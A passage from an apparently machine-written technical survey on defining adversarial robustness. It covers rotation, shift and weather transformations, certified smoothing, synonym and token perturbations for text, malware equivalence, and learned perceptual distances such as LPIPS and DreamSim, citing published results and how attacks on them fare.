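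Robustness to a list of transformations provably need not reduce ordinary accuracy, assuming unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent every invariant classifier, and label probabilities that stay the same across all transformed versions of a picture. If a picture is 90% likely to show a 6 at every tilt, then "6" is the best answer at every tilt, and a classifier loses no accuracy by always giving it. The same argument does not work for norm balls, because those around different pictures can overlap.

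In practice, nobody knows where a picture lies within its transformation set. A writer may already have tilted a 6 by 25 degrees, so rotating it by another 30 gives a tilt of 55. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml therefore search the whole range of angles around each picture, which covers more than the transformation set. Such a test can include a few pictures that the definition was meant to exclude.

### Attacks by rotation and shift

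Small rotations and shifts can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width or height, which is three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared several ways of choosing the change, including a grid search over 775 combinations (31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts) and a gradient search that applies 200 steps of PGD to the angle and the shifts. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary classifiers.

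| Dataset | Unchanged | Random change | Gradient search | Worst of 10 random changes | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Gradient search, the standard method inside norm balls, did worse than ten random guesses on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy no more than a random change did. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift and found many low peaks. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there, even if a much higher one is a few degrees away. On MNIST there were fewer peaks, but large flat regions gave the search no direction to follow. The angles that fool a classifier are also scattered, so a picture might be misclassified at 5 and 20 degrees but not at 12.

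Grid search works because there are only three numbers to choose. Trying two settings for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph would take $2^{3072}$ attempts. A grid can miss a harmful angle between its points, but when Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml tried a finer grid of 7,500 transformations in some experiments, accuracy fell only slightly further.

Rotating or shifting a picture caused errors even when its edges were not cut off. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by placing each picture on a larger black canvas. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

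Training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures raised accuracy under grid search to 58.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it reached only 32.9%, and accuracy on unchanged pictures fell by ten points. A better method was to make ten random versions of each training picture and train on the one with the highest loss. This took about six times as long as ordinary training, but it raised accuracy under grid search to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet. Accuracy on unchanged pictures fell by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and did not fall on ImageNet. These results fit the theorem about transformation sets, and the drops are much smaller than the usual drop in accuracy from training for norm-ball robustness.

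### Stretching, colour, blur and weather

An *elastic deformation* moves each pixel by its own amount, with neighbouring pixels moving almost together, as if the picture were printed on rubber. Engstrom and colleagues mention an earlier attack that optimised such displacements to cause mistakes. This attack can change an image in far more ways than a rotation can, and its limit is how smooth the displacements must be. It is harder to say when such a change goes too far, because a smooth but strong deformation can bend a 1 into a 7.

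For colour changes, *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) replaces each pixel value $x$ with $(1+c)x + b$, where $c$ changes the contrast and $b$ the brightness. If $c = 0$ and $b = 0.4$, a pixel with brightness 0.8 gets the value 1.2, but an ordinary image file cannot store values above 1. A camera would record 1 and lose the detail in bright areas. *TSS* leaves such values as they are, while one of the methods it is compared with clips them to the range from 0 to 1. "Brightness changes of up to 40%" can therefore refer to two different perturbation sets.

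The right limits also depend on what the classifier is for. Changing the hue does not affect whether an object is a car, but it can reverse the meaning of a traffic light by turning it from red to green.

Weather has no simple formula. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two standard collections of corrupted pictures, contain around 20 types of corruption, including artificial fog, snow and frost at several strengths. The pictures are fixed, so testing on them measures accuracy on particular examples of fog, not on the worst fog an attacker could find. One program also draws all the fog, and real fog may look different. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, instead trains classifiers on pictures altered by random mixtures of changes from broad families, which affect frequencies, pixel positions and colours, hoping to cover corruptions that nobody listed.

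### Certificates for named transformations

Li and colleagues extend randomized smoothing from pixel noise to transformations. To protect against shifts, for example, they shift the picture at random many times and return the classifier's most common answer. Shifting a picture by $\alpha$ and then by a random amount $\beta$ is the same as shifting it once by $\alpha + \beta$. An attacker's shift therefore only moves the centre of the random shifts, just as a pixel perturbation moves the centre of Gaussian noise. The formula from Cohen and colleagues then applies, with $\sigma$ and the radius measured in pixels of movement.

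On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified 50.0% of the test pictures against shifts of up to 100 pixels with $\sigma = 30$. That radius requires a label to win on about 99.96% of the shifted copies. With $\sigma = 20$, they certified none, because they used only 100,000 random copies. Even if all of them receive the same label, we can only conclude at the chosen confidence level that the label's true share is at least 99.993%, which gives a radius of about 76 pixels.

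Rotation is harder because the rotated pixels rarely land on the original grid, so the program has to blend neighbouring values. Rotating by 10 degrees and then by 20 blends them twice, and the result differs slightly from a single rotation of 30 degrees. Li and colleagues therefore rotate the picture to many sample angles (556 in one CIFAR-10 setting) and bound the $L_2$ distance from any other permitted rotation to the nearest sample. They use ordinary smoothing with pixel noise to certify an $L_2$ ball around each sample whose radius exceeds this distance. Together the balls cover every permitted angle, so norm balls can still help prove robustness to rotation, even though they describe rotations poorly.

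The table gives results for 500 ImageNet pictures. The last two columns show accuracy under the strongest attack tried.

| Permitted change | Certified accuracy | Protected, under attack | Ordinary, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, up to 40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
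| Shift, up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation, up to 30 degrees | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, up to 30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

The method works very well for brightness, contrast and blur. For rotation, the protected classifier was barely more accurate under attack than the ordinary one, and for scaling it was 13 points less accurate. The certificate also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures, because the classifier has to work on very noisy versions of them. The classifier protected against rotation got 46.2% of unrotated pictures right, compared with 74.4% for the ordinary classifier.

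Details of the operation also limit what the proof means. When Li and colleagues shift a picture, they fill the empty strip with a mirror image of the rest, but a camera that moves sideways captures new scenery. A shift of 100 pixels, nearly half the width of these pictures, can also push an object near the edge out of view. The certificate then guarantees the label of an object that may no longer be in the picture. The certified digit classifier that kept labeling an 8 as "3" had the same fault.

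Other methods prove robustness without random sampling. They calculate the range of values each pixel can take as the angle or shift varies, then check whether any picture within those ranges could change the answer. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) does this for rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and settles up to 32% more cases than earlier programs. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) made such checks 60 to 42,600 times faster, which was fast enough to use them during training, and also verified a network for autonomous driving.

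A camera can tilt or move in three dimensions, changing the picture in ways that flat rotations and shifts cannot reproduce. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, provide the first formal verification for such changes of perspective. For each pixel in the new view, they calculate which point of the original picture it would show and how the pixel's brightness varies as the camera turns. The brightness can rise and fall several times, so they enclose its curve between two chains of straight lines, using a bound on the curve's steepness to prove that it never crosses them. They pass these lines to a program that verifies the network.

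This works for flat scenes such as road markings, traffic signs and runways. The formula also holds for any scene if the camera only turns in place. If the camera moves past objects at different depths, nearby objects hide and reveal parts of the background, and a single picture does not contain the revealed parts. Durand and colleagues found weaknesses to camera motion in some of the networks from the annual verification competition and in a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible.

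Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, look for the worst combination of rotation, shift and scaling. Their program divides the range of settings into boxes, tests the centre of each and keeps dividing the boxes that could contain a worse combination. If the network's output changes at a limited rate, the search will eventually get as close as desired to the worst combination. If the search stops early, its bound depends on a rate estimated from the tested points, and the output could change faster between them, so the bound is good evidence but weaker than a proof. Across 18 ImageNet classifiers, those with more parameters tended to be more robust, and adding layers helped more than widening them.

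By late 2026, researchers could certify robustness to a useful set of simple changes, though doing so reduced accuracy or took more computing time. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) object that someone still has to choose the transformations in advance. They instead estimate the directions of natural variation from similar pictures in the dataset.

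### Synonyms, typos and paraphrases

Text has no direct equivalent of faint noise, because replacing a word always makes a visible change. One option is to give each word a list of permitted synonyms. If a sentence has 20 words with four synonyms each, the perturbation set contains $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, sentences. Most of them will sound odd, and some will have a different meaning.

Synonyms can form a chain, just as small rotations do. "Good" is close to "fine", "fine" to "passable" and "passable" to "mediocre", but a good film is not a mediocre one. Each replacement therefore has to be close to the original word, not just to the previous replacement. Even then, several individually harmless swaps can together change the meaning. A reviewer who calls a film "slow but moving" might accept "sluggish" for "slow" or "affecting" for "moving", but a reader could take "sluggish but affecting"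 for a more negative review.

A limit on typos has the opposite problem, because changing one letter can reverse the meaning, as when "The sound is now working" becomes "The sound is not working". People who want to change the label can often do it with one word, for example by replacing "happily" with "never" in "I would happily recommend this film". The number of edits is therefore no better than an $L_p$ norm at separating harmless changes from label-changing ones.

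Many of the rewordings we want a classifier to ignore are paraphrases, but nobody can list every paraphrase. Allowing "any sentence with the same meaning" requires someone or something to judge meaning. Using a person makes the test slow and expensive. If the judge is another language model, an attacker may find sentences that both models misjudge.

Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the task. Paraphrasing a film review should not change its sentiment, but it may remove the habits of style that identify its author. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI of classifiers built from language models, includes the task of identifying the longer of two words. In that task, a synonym or a typo can change the correct answer.

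The study avoids most of these problems by allowing only one operation, appending ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the text. It argues that a spam email is still spam with a few extra tokens at the end. One attack chooses the tokens at random, and a stronger one uses gradients to replace them one at a time. The researchers then trained the classifiers on successful attacks, with the original label as the correct answer. Larger models became robust with fewer examples and ended up more robust than smaller ones. Without this training, size improved robustness only slightly and inconsistently.

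Appending tokens is a sensible choice for spam but less safe for the film reviews in the same study, because ten tokens are enough to end a positive review with "Sorry, I was joking. I hated it." The attacks probably produced gibberish in most cases, but the definition allows this ending too, and a classifier that had learned to ignore the last ten tokens would misclassify the review. In a password-matching task, the definition also has to specify where the extra tokens go, because adding them to the password itself would turn a match into a mismatch.

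*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how smoothing can also certify a text classifier, by randomly replacing or masking words. For masking, suppose we hide each word with probability 0.9, classify what remains, and repeat this many times to find the most common answer. If an attacker has replaced four words, all four are hidden with probability $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, and the classifier then receives the same input as it would have without the attack. The winning label's share can therefore fall by at most about 34 percentage points. A label that won 90% of the time keeps at least about 56%, a majority, so replacing any four words cannot change the answer.

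This proof covers every replacement of four words, including replacing "happily" with "never". On the film review, it would guarantee the wrong answer. Restricting the attacker to approved synonyms would avoid most such cases, and the proof would still hold because it already covers all the sentences those synonyms can produce. But the usefulness of the guarantee would then depend on the quality of the synonym list.

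### Programs that must still run

For malware, the permitted changes can be defined as those that preserve the program's function, whatever their size. An attacker disguising a malicious program needs it to still run and do its harm, but doesn't care whether the file looks similar. Adding code that never runs can double a program's length without changing its behavior, while changing a single byte can stop it from working. A norm ball around a program would therefore exclude many useful disguises and include many broken files.

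A natural definition puts two programs in the same perturbation set if they behave identically on every input. This is more exact than any definition available for photographs, and it guarantees that both programs have the same label, provided that "malicious" refers only to what a program does. However, no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave identically. Running both in a test environment helps, but it covers only some inputs, and malware can check for a test environment and hide its malicious behavior there.

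Researchers can avoid this problem by listing operations that preserve behaviour by design, such as renaming variables, reordering instructions that do not affect each other, or adding unused data. Biggio and colleagues' add-only rule for PDF files is similar. Every program these operations produce is certain to work, but they leave out equivalent programs that a skilled programmer could write from scratch.

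Another difficulty arises when the classifier's input is a summary of the program, such as a list of the system functions it uses. An attack that changes the summary may produce a combination that no working program has. Li and colleagues suggest that their certificates could extend to malware attacks that alter a limited number of features while preserving the malicious function, but their experiments cover only images.

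An attacker also doesn't need to keep a program's behaviour identical. Someone stealing passwords can switch to another method, and the new program will behave differently but be just as malicious. Conversely, a backup program and ransomware may both encrypt all of a user's files and differ mainly in who receives the key. A detector that ignored this small difference would be over-invariant.

### What the list makes exact

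A list of named operations is concrete enough for people to discuss. A road safety engineer can say whether a camera might tilt by 10 degrees, but would find it much harder to say whether an $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255 is enough. The list also states what the attacker may do, so two laboratories can run the same test if they agree on details such as how to fill image edges left empty by a transformation.

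Checking whether a changed input is permitted is harder than with a norm ball, because we have to search for transformation settings that would turn the original input into the changed one. This search is feasible for a rotation and a shift, but not for a long series of paraphrases.

The sets can also be too exact. The rotated versions of a picture form a thin curve among all possible pictures, and any other small change takes the picture off that curve. Li and colleagues also certify combinations of rotation, brightness and a little pixel noise, to allow for an attacker who doesn't perform the named operation precisely. On ImageNet, they allow noise with an $L_2$ size of up to 0.05 and certify 26.6% of pictures. Rounding every colour value of such a picture to the nearest of 256 brightness steps typically makes a change of about 0.4, so saving the rotated picture as an ordinary image file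 can be enough to take it outside the certified set. The classifier would very probably still give the same answer, but the proof does not cover it.

Combinations create another problem because the limits usually apply to one operation at a time. People may recognise an object after a rotation of 30 degrees, heavy blur or a large drop in brightness, but not after all three. Combinations also reduce classifiers' accuracy more. Engstrom and colleagues found that when an attacker added pixel noise to rotations and shifts, the accuracy losses roughly added up.

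Listing a change does not guarantee that it preserves the true label. Someone has to choose each limit, such as 30 degrees of rotation, and a limit that suits most pictures may fail for a few. For example, a mark halfway between a 1 and a 7 may look like either digit depending on how it is tilted. A list still improves on a norm ball because people can judge several concrete changes instead of one abstract distance.

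### Can the list ever be complete?

An attacker can always look for a change that is not on the list. A classifier that withstands rotations, blur and fog may still fail when someone puts a sticker on the object. Training on one range of a transformation also may not protect against the rest of it. Modas gives the example that training on rotations of up to 10 degrees might not be enough for larger ones. He calls formalising adversarial examples "ill-posed", because the definition depends on the data and people differ in what they can perceive.

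Aleksander Mądry, whose group gave adversarial training its standard form, takes the objection further in *Robust ML*, the slides for his September 2023 keynote at a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop on automated vehicles. He begins with norm balls and adds rotations, corruptions, patches and features of a three-dimensional scene. For a picture of a ship, these features include the weather, the time of day and the colours of the hull and flag. He then questions whether anyone can find an explicit specification, and says that writing one "goes against what we need ML for".

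The slides do not spell out this last step, but another set, *can machine learning ever be trustworthy*, makes the point more fully. If we could specify precisely what a model should do, we would not need machine learning. People train a classifier to recognise ships because they cannot write down what makes a picture show a ship. A complete list of harmless changes would have to include much of what they cannot write down.

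Mądry concludes that researchers should aim for "Monitoring (& auditing)—not certification". He wants tools that help people find, understand and fix a model's consistent failures. One such tool might show that a classifier recognises cats indoors but often misses them outside. Another edits the model, so that a classifier that has learned to expect cars on roads can treat snow like road. Others trace a prediction back to the training examples that influenced it most. The advantage is that people can usually recognise a particular mistake even if they cannot write a rule that covers all such mistakes.

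A more recent mathematical result supports part of his case. In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. Vassilev adapts Gödel's argument that no finite set of axioms can settle every mathematical question, and he recommends constantly searching for new attacks, making regular updates and planning for quick recovery. The proof concerns guardrails that must work against every possible prompt, so it does not contradict certificates with a limited scope, such as a proof that a classifier is stable when an attacker replaces any four words.

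Certification can be useful even though the argument against a complete specification is strong. A partial list can reveal real defects, as Engstrom and colleagues' three-pixel shifts did, and the slides that reject a precise specification still express hope of verifying "certain properties". But users may expect too much from the word "guaranteed". Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that such expectations can create security risks, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certificates. A certificate for rotations of up to 30 degrees should state that limit, how the software fills the edges and whether it allows for rounding.

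Monitoring also has a serious weakness in the worst case, because it mostly relies on failures that have already happened. This may be acceptable for a photo library, where a missed cat does little harm and the developers can correct the model the next day. It is much less acceptable for a classifier that helps an aircraft find the runway. An attacker who has found a new weakness can also save it for the moment when it does the most damage. Durand and colleagues argue that regulated industries need formal guarantees for the conditions they can foresee, and camera motion during a landing is one of them. Changes that nobody foresaw can't be listed in advance and certified against, so monitoring is the more realistic protection for those.

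## Distances based on human perception

A list of transformations covers only the changes that someone thought to include. If a program could measure how different two pictures look to people, the perturbation set could instead contain every picture that looks close enough to the original, whether it differs by noise, a small shift or a slight change of colour.

### Invisible changes and harmless changes

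A changed image can count as close enough to the original if people cannot see the change, or if they can see it but still give the image the same label. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) distinguishes these two standards and uses the first. It therefore excludes an obvious patch stuck onto a photograph, even if the patch does not change what the photograph shows.

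Many other harmless changes are just as visible, such as a rotation of 20 degrees, falling snow or a red car repainted blue. A classifier could ignore every invisible change and still fail on all of these.

An invisible change can alter the true label. Suppose we turn a 3 into an 8 in a thousand steps, each too small to see. People call the first picture a 3 and the last one an 8, so the label must change or become unclear somewhere along the way. An invisible change can also matter when the label depends on a fine measurement. If a classifier has to report whether a pressure gauge reads above 100, moving the needle by a fraction of a pixel can change the correct answer. This hardly matters for a clear photograph of a dog, which is many invisible steps away from any other animal. In general, though, the set of invisible changes and the set of changes that preserve the label only partly overlap.

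Whether people notice a change also depends on the test. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people two pictures for one second each, separated by a quarter-second blank screen, and asked whether the pictures were the same. People called 4.1% of identical pairs different. The table shows how often they noticed attacks of two strengths. The JPEG attack alters the numbers that a compressed image file stores, and the spatial attack moves pixels by small amounts.

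| Attack | Noticed at medium strength | Noticed at large strength |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ (4/255 and 8/255) | 11% | 39% |
| $L_2$ (4.7 and 9.4) | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 16% | 51% |
| Spatial | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 42% | 75% |

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* reported that people spotted changes of 8/255 more than 80% of the time, about twice as often as here. Different pictures or a different way of asking might explain the gap, but there is no single radius at which changes become visible. The recolouring attack also shows why the two standards need different sets, because people noticed most of the strong recolourings even though a picture of a dog still shows a dog when its colours are slightly odd.

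### How LPIPS compares two pictures

No formula gives the difference people see between two pictures, so researchers approximate it with a neural network. The best-known approximation is *LPIPS* (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. An image network processes a picture in layers. Each layer produces a grid, and each position in the grid holds a list of numbers, called activations, that respond to different patterns in that part of the picture. LPIPS takes a network that has already learned another task, usually classification, and compares its activations for the two pictures:

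1. Run both pictures through the network and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each grid position, scale the list of activations so that it has length 1.
3. Subtract one picture's scaled list from the other's, and multiply each difference by a weight.
4. Square the results and add them up, average over the grid positions, and add the layers together.

As a formula, this is

$$d(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_i \big\| w_l \odot \big(a_{l,i}(x) - a_{l,i}(x')\big) \big\|_2^2$$

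where $a_{l,i}(x)$ is the scaled list at position $i$ of layer $l$, $N_l$ is the number of positions in that layer, $w_l$ is the list of weights, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.

Suppose the activations at one position are (3, 4) for the first picture and (4, 3) for the second. Scaling each to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the difference is (−0.2, 0.2). With both weights equal to 1, this position contributes 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Halving the second weight reduces the contribution to 0.05. If the second picture's activations were (6, 8), the contribution would be zero, because scaling removes differences in overall strength.

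The weights come from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues showed people a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. They then left the network unchanged and fitted only the weights (1,472 for one network) so that the distances would predict people's choices.

Without fitted weights, three classification networks matched 67.0% to 68.9% of people's choices. $L_2$ distance matched 63.2%, and SSIM, an older measure that compares small patches of two pictures, matched 63.1%. People agreed with each other only 73.9% of the time, and guessing would give 50%, so the networks closed about a third to a half of the gap between $L_2$ distance and human agreement. Fitting the weights added another 0.3 to 1.5 points on the output of real image-processing programs, such as ones that sharpen or colour photographs. Retraining the whole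 network on the human judgements improved predictions for the kinds of distortion used in training but worsened them for the output of those real programs.

### DreamSim

LPIPS works on small patches and mostly captures differences in texture and colour. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, wanted a distance for whole pictures that differ in pose, layout or the number of objects. Their distance, also called DreamSim, runs each picture through three large image networks and joins their outputs into one long list $f(x)$. It then measures the angle between the two lists:

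$$d(x, x') = 1 - \frac{f(x) \cdot f(x')}{\|f(x)\|_2 \, \|f(x')\|_2}$$

The distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

To fit the distance to human judgments, Fu and colleagues used an image generator to make 100,000 sets of three pictures of the same kind of thing. People chose which of two pictures looked more like the third. The researchers kept only the 20,019 sets that had at least six votes, all for the same picture. They then adjusted less than 1% of the parameters of the networks that compute the distance, to reduce the loss $\max(0,\, 0.05 - g)$, where $g$ is the third picture's distance to the rejected picture minus its distance to the chosen one. The loss is zero when the chosen picture is closer by at least 0.05.

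This raised agreement with people from 90.8% to 96.2% on sets not used in training. The 96.2% figure is not comparable with the 69% for LPIPS, because Fu and colleagues removed every set on which people disagreed.

A distance that predicts which pictures look alike may be poor at predicting which share a label. Training on these judgements made the networks better at predicting how people compare blurred or noisy patches, but worse at predicting which kinds of object people consider alike. Fu and colleagues suggest that quick judgements depend more on appearance than on category. If so, a sitting cat might be closer to a sitting fox than to a leaping cat. Perceptual distances are therefore better suited to the first standard, changes that people can't see, than to the second.

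### Adversarial training with a perceptual distance

Laidlaw and colleagues built a perturbation set from LPIPS. They left out the fitted weights and joined all the scaled activations of a picture into one list $\phi(x)$, after dividing each layer by the square root of its number of positions. The set is then

$$U(x) = \{x' : \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 \leq \epsilon\}$$

This set is a ball in the space of activations, but it can have a very complicated shape in the space of pictures. *Perceptual adversarial training* uses the same formula as Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, but replaces the norm ball with this set.

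The inner search is harder because no simple rule finds the nearest picture inside the set. The attack used in training therefore lets the picture leave the set, at a price. It looks for a picture that maximises

$$L(f(x'), y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\, \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 - \epsilon\big)$$

The penalty is zero inside the set and grows with distance from it. The attack raises $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 as it runs, which pushes the picture back towards the set. The result may still lie slightly outside, which does little harm in training. For testing, Laidlaw and colleagues use a slower version that tries several penalties and then moves the picture back inside.

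The activations can come from a separate network, such as AlexNet, or from the classifier itself, in which case the distance changes as the classifier learns. The table gives results for ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes. The attacks have the medium strengths from the visibility study, and perceptual training used none of the first five. "All five" is the share of pictures that a classifier gets right under each of those five attacks. The last row shows accuracy under the perceptual attack, with the distance computed from AlexNet's activations.

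| Attack | Ordinary training | $L_\infty$ training | $L_2$ training | Perceptual training, own activations | Perceptual training, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.0% | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 46.8% |
| $L_2$ | 0.0% | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% | 41.0% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% | 55.9% |
| Spatial | 0.0% | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% | 39.0% |
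| Recolouring | 2.4% | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% | 40.8% |
| All five | 0.0% | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Perceptual | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.6% |

Both versions of perceptual training at least doubled the best combined score for the five attacks, and their accuracy on unchanged pictures was only slightly lower than that of $L_2$ training. The improvement came almost entirely from the spatial and recolouring attacks, and $L_2$ training did about as well against the other three.

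In the last row, the strongest attack within an LPIPS ball left only 2.4% accuracy, although perceptual training was meant to make the classifier robust throughout such a ball. This is partly because the test measured distance with a network other than the classifier. When the attack measured distance using the classifier's own activations and half the bound, because these distances are smaller, accuracy never fell below 39.6%. Two networks that both approximate human vision can therefore define very different perturbation sets.

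LPIPS distance also predicts visibility better on average than in particular cases. Across seven attacks at three strengths each, the average distance had a 0.94 correlation with the share of changes that people noticed. But Laidlaw and colleagues also tried two perceptual attacks with the same LPIPS bound of 0.5, and people noticed 27% of the changes from one and 9% from the other.

On CIFAR-10, the size of the set mattered a good deal. Perceptual training with AlexNet and a bound of 1.0 gave 27.8% accuracy under all four attacks in the test. The best $L_p$ method reached 4.6%, and training on the worst of the four attacks reached 21.4%. However, the average test attack had an AlexNet distance of 1.13, so the set used in training almost covered it. With a bound of 0.7, accuracy under the attacks fell to 16.7%, although accuracy on unchanged pictures rose from 71.6% to 80.0%. Perceptual training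 seems to work mainly because one set of reasonable size covers many kinds of attack, and less because the classifier learns to resist changes far outside that set.

### Attacks on the distance itself

Mangal and colleagues objected that an attacker might fool a learned distance as well as the classifier. The attacker could craft an invisible change that is assigned a large distance, so that the changed picture falls outside the perturbation set and robustness within the set gives no protection. Or the attacker could craft a label-changing edit that is assigned a small distance, so that the set includes it and training teaches the classifier to ignore it.

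Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, showed that the first is easy. They took 12,227 sets of patches on which people unanimously preferred one of two distorted versions, and perturbed the version that the distance ranked closer to the original until the ranking flipped. PGD could change each value by at most about 4/255. The table's last column assumes that the attacker leaves the distance's existing mistakes alone. DISTS is a learned distance that compares overall texture and structure rather than individual pixels.

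| Distance | Correct before the attack | Correct judgements flipped | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ | 80% | 24% | 61% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 38% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 78% | 20% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 90% | 88% | 11% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 72% |

LPIPS predicted people's choices better than $L_2$ distance before the attack and much worse after it. DISTS shows that a distance can match people's choices well and still resist this attack, but changing a single pixel flipped 67% of its correct judgements, compared with 82% for LPIPS with AlexNet and 18% for SSIM.

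An attacker may not know which distance a system uses, so Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 pictures that fooled LPIPS and tested them on 18 other distances. The strongest attack, which moved pixels and also changed their values, flipped 10% to 43% of the correct judgements, depending on the distance. Checking pictures with a second, secret distance would stop many of these attacks, but far from all.

DreamSim is even easier to fool. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo et al., 2023) found that its agreement with people fell from 96.2% to 46.3% under perturbations with an $L_2$ size of 0.5, and to 0.9% at a size of 2. On a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of size 2 can be as faint as 1.3 brightness steps per value. The researchers also chose perturbations to increase DreamSim's distance between a picture and its altered copy. Perturbations of size 1 raised this distance from 0 to about 0.6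 on average, which is as large as the distance between pictures of clearly different things.

A set of pictures within a small DreamSim distance therefore leaves out many invisible changes. This is a serious fault if the set is used to define robustness, but a smaller one if it is used only for training. Laidlaw and colleagues measured accuracy under the $L_p$, spatial and recolouring attacks without relying on LPIPS, so those gains in accuracy are real even if LPIPS is easy to fool.

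These experiments did not test whether an attacker can hide a label-changing edit. Hiding one is probably harder with LPIPS than with a distance that uses only a network's final output, because LPIPS also uses the early layers, which respond to local detail such as a new pen stroke.

One remedy is to train the distance on attacked pictures, as the same team did for LPIPS in *R-LPIPS* (2023). This gives no guarantee. LipSim does give one, because its network $f$ can never move its output further than the input moves. The output also always has length 1, so the distance is simply $1 - f(x) \cdot f(x')$, and a perturbation $\delta$ of one picture can change it by at most

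$$|f(x+\delta) \cdot f(x') - f(x) \cdot f(x')| \leq \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \leq \|\delta\|_2$$

LipSim agreed with people on 85.6% of choices, about 11 points less than DreamSim, but agreed on 72.2% under attacks of size 2. Its certificates cover much smaller changes. One version of LipSim that agreed with people 82.9% of the time had certified agreement of 66.4% at an $L_2$ size of 0.14 and 23.5% at 0.42. The guarantee also relies on an $L_2$ ball, so showing that the perceptual distance is reliable depends on the kind of norm ball it was meant to replace.

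### Small perturbations also affect people

All of these methods treat human judgement as a fixed standard. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They perturbed photographs by up to 32/255 to fool a group of image networks, then showed each image to people for about 70 milliseconds. People chose the wrong class more often than they did with the same perturbation flipped upside down, so the pattern mattered, not just the loss of picture quality.

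Adversarial changes to an image can influence people's judgments even without time pressure. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave people unlimited time to compare two altered versions of a photograph. When asked which version looked more like a cat, for instance, people tended to choose the one perturbed towards "cat", even if neither showed a cat. The bias was small but still above chance when no pixel value had changed by more than 2/255. The effect was far larger in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, where most answers matched the category that the researchers had targeted and longer viewing made little difference.

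These results differ in what they imply about the true label. A person who misreads a picture shown for 70 milliseconds would probably correct the mistake with more time, so careful judges would still give it the same label. Someone who finds one picture of a vase slightly more cat-like than another would still call both vases. Only Gaziv and colleagues' pictures seem to have changed what people thought they were looking at.

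The experiments suggest that a change too faint to notice can still affect people. They also show that a definition based on human judgement has to state the viewing conditions. A driver may see a road sign only briefly, while a radiologist can study a scan for several minutes, so a perturbation that would mislead the driver might not mislead the radiologist.

### The highest score a human-like classifier could reach

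Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a classifier that judges pictures exactly as people do would score only about 90% on CIFAR-10 at the usual $L_\infty$ radius. The best classifier scores 74%, about 82% of that. A score well above 90% would be a warning sign, because the classifier would have to keep the original label on pictures that now look like something else.

The 90% is an estimate, not a fixed property of CIFAR-10. It comes from pictures designed to fool the researchers' own classifier, which still makes many mistakes that people do not. An attack on a truly human-like classifier would search specifically for pictures that people misjudge and would probably find more of them, so the real limit may be below 90%. The limit also depends on the radius and on how ambiguous the original pictures are. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so a few altered pixels can hide much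 of an animal. Larger photographs might well have a higher limit at the same radius.

### Are human-like models more robust?

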